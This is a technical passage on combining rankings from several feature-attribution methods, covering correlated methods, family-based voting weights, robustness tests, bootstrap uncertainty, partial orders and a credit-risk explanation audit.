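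The methods therefore need to differ in whatever could cause the error. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) recommend checking claims about explanations with at least two methods that have different mathematical foundations. The two methods they used, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both compute heatmaps from gradients at a late layer of an image network. Even these disagreed about which of three networks kept the most stable explanations during further training on chest X-rays. InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.78 against 0.70 on a measure of overlap) but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69). Despite this disagreement, both methods could still share any error that comes from using gradients.

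Elangovan and Ting object to combining methods that disagree, because a composite score does not show which conclusion should guide a decision. The objection is sound when the methods measure different things, but weaker when the disagreement comes from noise.

### One vote per family

The simplest way to keep similar methods from dominating the vote is to group them and give each group one vote, divided equally among its members. In the earlier example, where three of the five methods are copies of one another, this raises the accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784. That is still below the 0.837 of five independent methods, because the five methods here provide only three independent rankings.

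Grouping can also go too far. Suppose four methods form a family and two others are independent of it and of each other. All six have an error variance of 1, and the table gives the variance of the combined error.

| Correlation within the family | One vote per method | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Here grouping helps only if the correlation is above one third. Below that, the four methods provide enough separate information to justify more than one vote combined. A family vote also gives a weak method more influence if it is the only member of its family, so the engineer should check that method's accuracy first.

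A harder problem is that the right families depend on which error the engineer is worried about:

| Possible shared error | Methods that can share it | Methods that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature equal to its baseline scores zero | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP, occlusion | Saliency |
| Unnatural inputs | SHAP, occlusion, LIME | Saliency |
| Insensitivity to later layers | Positive-only LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP, occlusion, LIME |
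| Attention weights treated as fixed | Some LRP variants for transformers | AttnLRP, SHAP, occlusion |

SHAP and integrated gradients fall into different groups if methods are grouped by procedure, but into the same group if they are grouped by baseline. No single grouping removes every shared error, so it makes sense to group by the error most likely to affect the target ranking. Saliency avoids three of the four shared errors, but it measures the effect of small input changes, so it is a poor substitute if the target ranking is based on the effect of removing features.

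### Reducing the weight of correlated methods

An engineer can give less weight to methods whose errors overlap, instead of dividing the methods into sharply separated families. Where the target is measurable, the fitted weights of Decker and colleagues do this automatically, because their calculation includes how much each pair of methods errs together.

Without a measured target, only the correlation between the rankings is available, and it reflects shared accuracy as well as shared error. Suppose the target scores have a variance of 4 across items, and three methods have independent errors, with variance 1 for two good methods and 16 for a poor one. The good methods correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.4 with the poor one, although no two methods share any error. If each method's weight is proportional to 1 minus its average correlation with the others, the poor method gets 43% of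 the weight and the good ones get 29% each. The variance of the combined error is then 3.1, compared with 2.0 for equal weights and 1 for either good method alone.

Giving more weight to methods that agree favours groups of methods that share a bias. Reducing their weight because they agree favours noisy methods instead. If nobody can measure what the methods are meant to estimate, it is safer to reduce weights only where there is a known reason for the overlap, such as a common formula.

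### Adding a method that works differently

A method from outside the family can correct a shared error only if it has enough weight in the vote. If five gradient methods rank two features in the wrong order and occlusion ranks them correctly, the wrong order still wins an equal vote five to one. With one vote per family, the result is a tie. The tie shows that the order is disputed, but to settle it the engineer needs a third family that is about as accurate as the other two and does not share the suspected error.

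The new method also has to be good enough to improve the vote. In the previous section's circuit experiments, adding edge pruning to three closely related methods improved the results, but edge pruning alone achieved most of that gain.

When the families disagree on only a few items, querying the model directly may be the best outside method. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the inputs, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. For so few items, querying may still take less work than finding a third family of methods.

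## Checking the combined ranking and reporting what stays unresolved

Methods also agree when they share an error, so a combined ranking has to be checked with tests that it could fail. The first test compares it with the best single method, because a combined ranking that does worse needs no further testing.

### Comparing the vote with the best single method

As in the selection procedure, the engineer should choose the best single method on the same inputs used to choose the voters and weights, then compare it with the combined ranking on fresh inputs.

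The intervention should also be new, because weights can overfit one replacement value just as they can overfit one set of inputs. If the engineer fitted the weights by replacing each feature with its average, the test can use values from similar inputs instead. The new intervention still has to suit the purpose of the ranking, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that two reasonable criteria can put the same explanations in opposite orders. It is best to write down the test before looking at any results.

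Small details of the intervention affect the test results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested scores by steering, which pushes a language model's activations along one internal feature at a time. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction, so a vote could pass a test of effect size but fail a test of direction. Steering only the last token also gave better results on size than steering every token.

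If the vote does better than the single method under the old intervention but worse under the new one, the weights probably fit the metric rather than the model. It is then worth trying equal weights on fresh inputs. If the vote does worse under both interventions, or its lead is no larger than the variation between resamples, the engineer should use the single method.

### Removing one method, then one family

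The next test is to drop each method in turn, then each family of related methods. Take the earlier profile in which three methods rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A:

| Methods removed | Kemeny | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| None | A > B > C | B > A > C |
| One that ranks A > B > C | B above C, A anywhere | B > A > C |
| One that ranks B > C > A | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| All three that rank A > B > C | B > C > A | B > C > A |

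Under either rule, a single method can determine whether the top-ranked item stays first. If the three methods that favour A share a formula, A's lead under Kemeny comes entirely from that formula.

If removing a method raises the test score, that method was harming the vote. If removing it makes the score collapse, the vote depended mostly on that method, which may do as well alone. A dominant family of methods is harder to notice, because removing one member leaves the others in place, and only removing the whole family changes the top items. A ranking that changes little after every removal may still contain an error that all the families share.

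If an engineer drops a method because of this test, they have used the test inputs for selection and need new inputs for the final comparison.

### Replacing one voter's ranks with random ones

Removing a method also changes the number of votes, which can create ties or shift a majority. Shuffling its ranks keeps the number of votes and the weights fixed, and destroys only the information in their order. In the neuron-pruning experiments, the vote with shuffled ranks achieved most of the original vote's improvement over LRP.

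In the earlier example of three independent methods with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the majority is right 82.6% of the time. Replacing the ranks from one of the weaker methods with random ones lowers this to 75%. A drop like this shows that the method's ranking helps. If the score stays the same, the method's order adds nothing, and any gain from including it comes from something else.

Shuffling a method's ranking can also raise the score. If the two weaker methods are copies of each other, they always outvote the strongest, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Randomising one copy raises this to 75%. A rise suggests that the shuffled method is inaccurate or repeats another method's errors. A single shuffle can change the score by chance, so the engineer should average over many. If the rankings are of neurons, shuffling within each layer tests whether a method's order inside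 layers affects the score.

### Resampling the data

The last test measures how much the ranking depends on the particular inputs. The engineer draws inputs at random with replacement, recomputes the combined ranking, repeats this a few hundred times, and records how often each pair changes order. The engineer should also use new seeds to rerun any method that relies on random sampling.

This procedure, the bootstrap, makes the order of close pairs look more certain than it is. If two items are exactly tied, the share of resamples that put the first one ahead is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%, so one time in ten, at least 95% of the resamples will put the same item first. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) recommends drawing fewer inputs than the dataset contains, which makes each resample noisier. With a quarter of the inputs, this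 happens to tied items only about one time in a thousand, although the engineer will also miss more real differences. In a ranking of schools, samples of 35.5% of the original size made the intervals for each school's position 58% longer on average.

*An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using the bootstrap for ranks at all. An alternative is to test each pair of features directly and correct for the number of tests. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) uses the results to give a range for each feature's position. If 3 of 10 features are significantly more important than a given feature and 4 are significantly less important, its position lies between 4 and 6. With 95% confidence, all the ranges are correct at once.

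Sometimes the data support a shortlist but not its order. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives separate tests for the two. To check the order, Goldwasser and Hooker compare the top feature with every feature below it, then do the same for the second, and stop at the first position they cannot confirm. To check a top five, they compare each feature inside it only with those outside. They also warn against adding samples until an ordinary test becomes significant, because each repeated test is another chance of a false positive.

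The combined ranking fails the resampling test if two features often swap order or if a feature's rank varies widely across resamples. More inputs may settle the order of two features that differ slightly, but not of two that are truly tied. Resampling also cannot detect a systematic error, because the error recurs in every resample.

### When no single ranking should be given

Some combined rankings should not be reported as a single list. If the top items change when a family of methods is removed from the vote, the order of those items is unresolved. If two interventions matter equally and have different target rankings, the reader needs one ranking for each. If readers will read the ranking as describing the data, strongly correlated features may have no definite order.

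*The Attribution Impossibility* proves the last point for features that are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can largely substitute for the other. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical in the data, and two training runs produce

$$f = 3x_1 + x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = x_1 + 3x_2 .$$

Suppose two models, $f$ and $g$, make almost the same predictions, but $f$ gives $x_1$ a higher importance score than $x_2$ and $g$ does the reverse. A ranking is faithful to a model if it follows that model's importance scores, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. No ranking can have all three properties here. Using one order for both models is unfaithful to one of them, changing the order with the model is unstable, and declaring a tie is incomplete. The proof assumes only that training can produce models with opposite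 orders.

In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important, so correlation alone was not enough to make the order unstable.

### What averaging over retrained models can repair

The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness by reporting features with no clear difference as tied. It trains many models independently and averages their SHAP scores. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) tests DASH on artificial data with correlations of 0.9 within groups of features. The average Spearman correlation between rankings from repeated runs was 0.958 for the best single model and 0.977 for DASH. Plain averaging over models with different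 random seeds also reached 0.977, so most of the benefit comes from training the models independently.

Averaging reduces variation from the dataset much less than variation from the training seed. When Caraker and colleagues varied the two separately, DASH reduced seed variation by 86% and data variation by 31%.

The averages of two equally important features almost always differ slightly, so sorting by average still puts them in an arbitrary order. *The Attribution Impossibility* therefore treats a pair as tied unless the average gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. With 25 models, a gap of 1.96 standard errors is only 0.39 standard deviations, so by the paper's own formula about 35% of single models would reverse the pair. This contradicts the paper's figure of at most about 2.5% for gaps above the threshold.

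Close pairs can also need many models. The two tumour measurements still swapped order 29.8% of the time when averaging over 25 models. The reported rate is zero for 50 models, but the team trained only 50, so every average of 50 probably used the same models. The team's formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed to reduce the rate to 5%.

Retraining one type of model also cannot show how another type would rank the features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from models that made the same prediction. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear one. Part of this gap may come from using different SHAP algorithms for the two types.

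Finally, averaging scores across models does not explain any one deployed model. Averaging over $f$ and $g$ gives both features a score of 2, but if a lender deploys $f$, changing $x_1$ still has three times the effect of an equal change in $x_2$. The impossibility result does not rule out a correct ranking for $f$, and a vote among attribution methods may still find it.

### Keeping only the comparisons that everyone supports

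A partial order leaves some pairs of features unordered. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) build one from agreement among models instead of among attribution methods. They accept every model whose error is below a chosen limit, and rank one feature above another only if all the accepted models agree. They also leave out any feature whose attribution is positive in some accepted models and negative in others.

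Their small example compares attributions from five neural networks for a prediction in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. Four networks rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, as do the average score and the average rank. The network that ranks $x_1$ higher has the second-lowest error, so there is no good reason to ignore it. The partial order places both features above $x_3$ but does not rank one above the other. It omits $x_4$, an irrelevant feature whose attribution varies in sign.

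Laberge and colleagues prove that the partial order never contradicts the averaged rankings, provided that all the averaged models are among those accepted. If every model scores one feature above another, so does the average. Unanimous comparisons also cannot form a cycle, but comparisons accepted at a lower threshold can. For example, if five methods rank the items ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, four of the five support each comparison in the cycle A > B > C > D > E > A.

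A looser error limit admits more models and leaves fewer unanimous comparisons. The team therefore plots the share of comparisons that stay unanimous at each limit and picks a limit at a bend in the curve, so that the reported comparisons should still hold if the limit were slightly looser. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that on image data, the average overlap between models' attributions hardly changed with the limit. Unanimity is more sensitive to the limit because one additional model can break it.

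The same idea works for attribution methods. On the A, B, C profile, all five methods agree only that B ranks above C, so the partial order allows A to come first, second or third. The Borda ranking, B > A > C, is consistent with this partial order, but none of the five methods gave it. Reporting "B above C, with A unresolved" is less convenient than reporting a full ranking, but it does not overstate how certain the order is.

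Requiring unanimity discards a lot of information. If five independent methods are each right 80% of the time, all five agree on only a third of pairs, although they are almost always right on those. A majority vote orders every pair and is right 94% of the time. Unanimity suits cases in which a wrong comparison does much more harm than a missing one. It also lets any one method block a comparison, so only methods that perform nearly as well as the best one should be included.

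### The credit-risk audit and the case for voting

Pratama and Tseng audited a system that predicts loan defaults, averages normalised SHAP and LIME scores, and passes the top four features to a small language model, which writes the explanation. As the first section noted, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but had a $\tau$ of only 0.43 on them, so they ordered 8 of the 28 pairs differently. Pratama and Tseng argue that averaging such rankings creates an artefact, a third order that depends on how the engineer normalised the scores. Because the system keeps only four features, the normalisation can change which reasons an applicant receives. Instead of averaging, they would take the intersection or union of the two feature sets and weight the features equally.

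In one checked case, the language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and loan purpose raised the risk, although the combined scores showed all three lowering it. It also left out the loan amount, which had the largest score. This is a serious failure, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it happens. The combined scores had the right signs before the language model used them, so averaging did not cause the reversal.

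The argument about artefacts is right if SHAP and LIME measure different quantities. They probably do here, because they define a feature's contribution differently, but a low correlation between them does not prove it. Two methods that measure the same target can also correlate weakly if both are noisy, and a vote between them can still be useful. If each has independent errors as large as the real differences between features, they correlate at 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with the target, while their average correlates at 0.82 with the target.

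Eight features are also too few for a firm conclusion, since $\tau$ would have to reach 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level. The agreement on which features belong in the top ten is weak evidence too, because two random top tens from 17 features would share 5.9 on average, and eight or more about one time in twenty.

A direct test would be more informative than either statistic. For a sample of applicants, the engineer could replace each of the eight features in turn with a typical value and record how the predicted risk changes. This takes eight extra predictions per applicant for each set of replacement values. If the average order matches those effects better than SHAP or LIME alone on new applicants, it is useful even though the two methods disagree. Otherwise, the engineer should use whichever method matches them better or report only the shortlist.

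### What to report beside the ranking

A reader can judge a combined ranking if it comes with the following:

- the intervention that defines the target ranking, including the replacement value and the output
- the methods, their families and weights, the voting rule, and the treatment of signs and ties
- the result against the best single method on fresh inputs, with its uncertainty and the name of the test
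- a range of positions for each important item, and the pairs that remain unordered
- any top item that changes place when one method or family leaves the vote
- whether the ranking describes one deployed model or the data, and in the second case, how many models of which types the engineer trained and which groups of features are interchangeable
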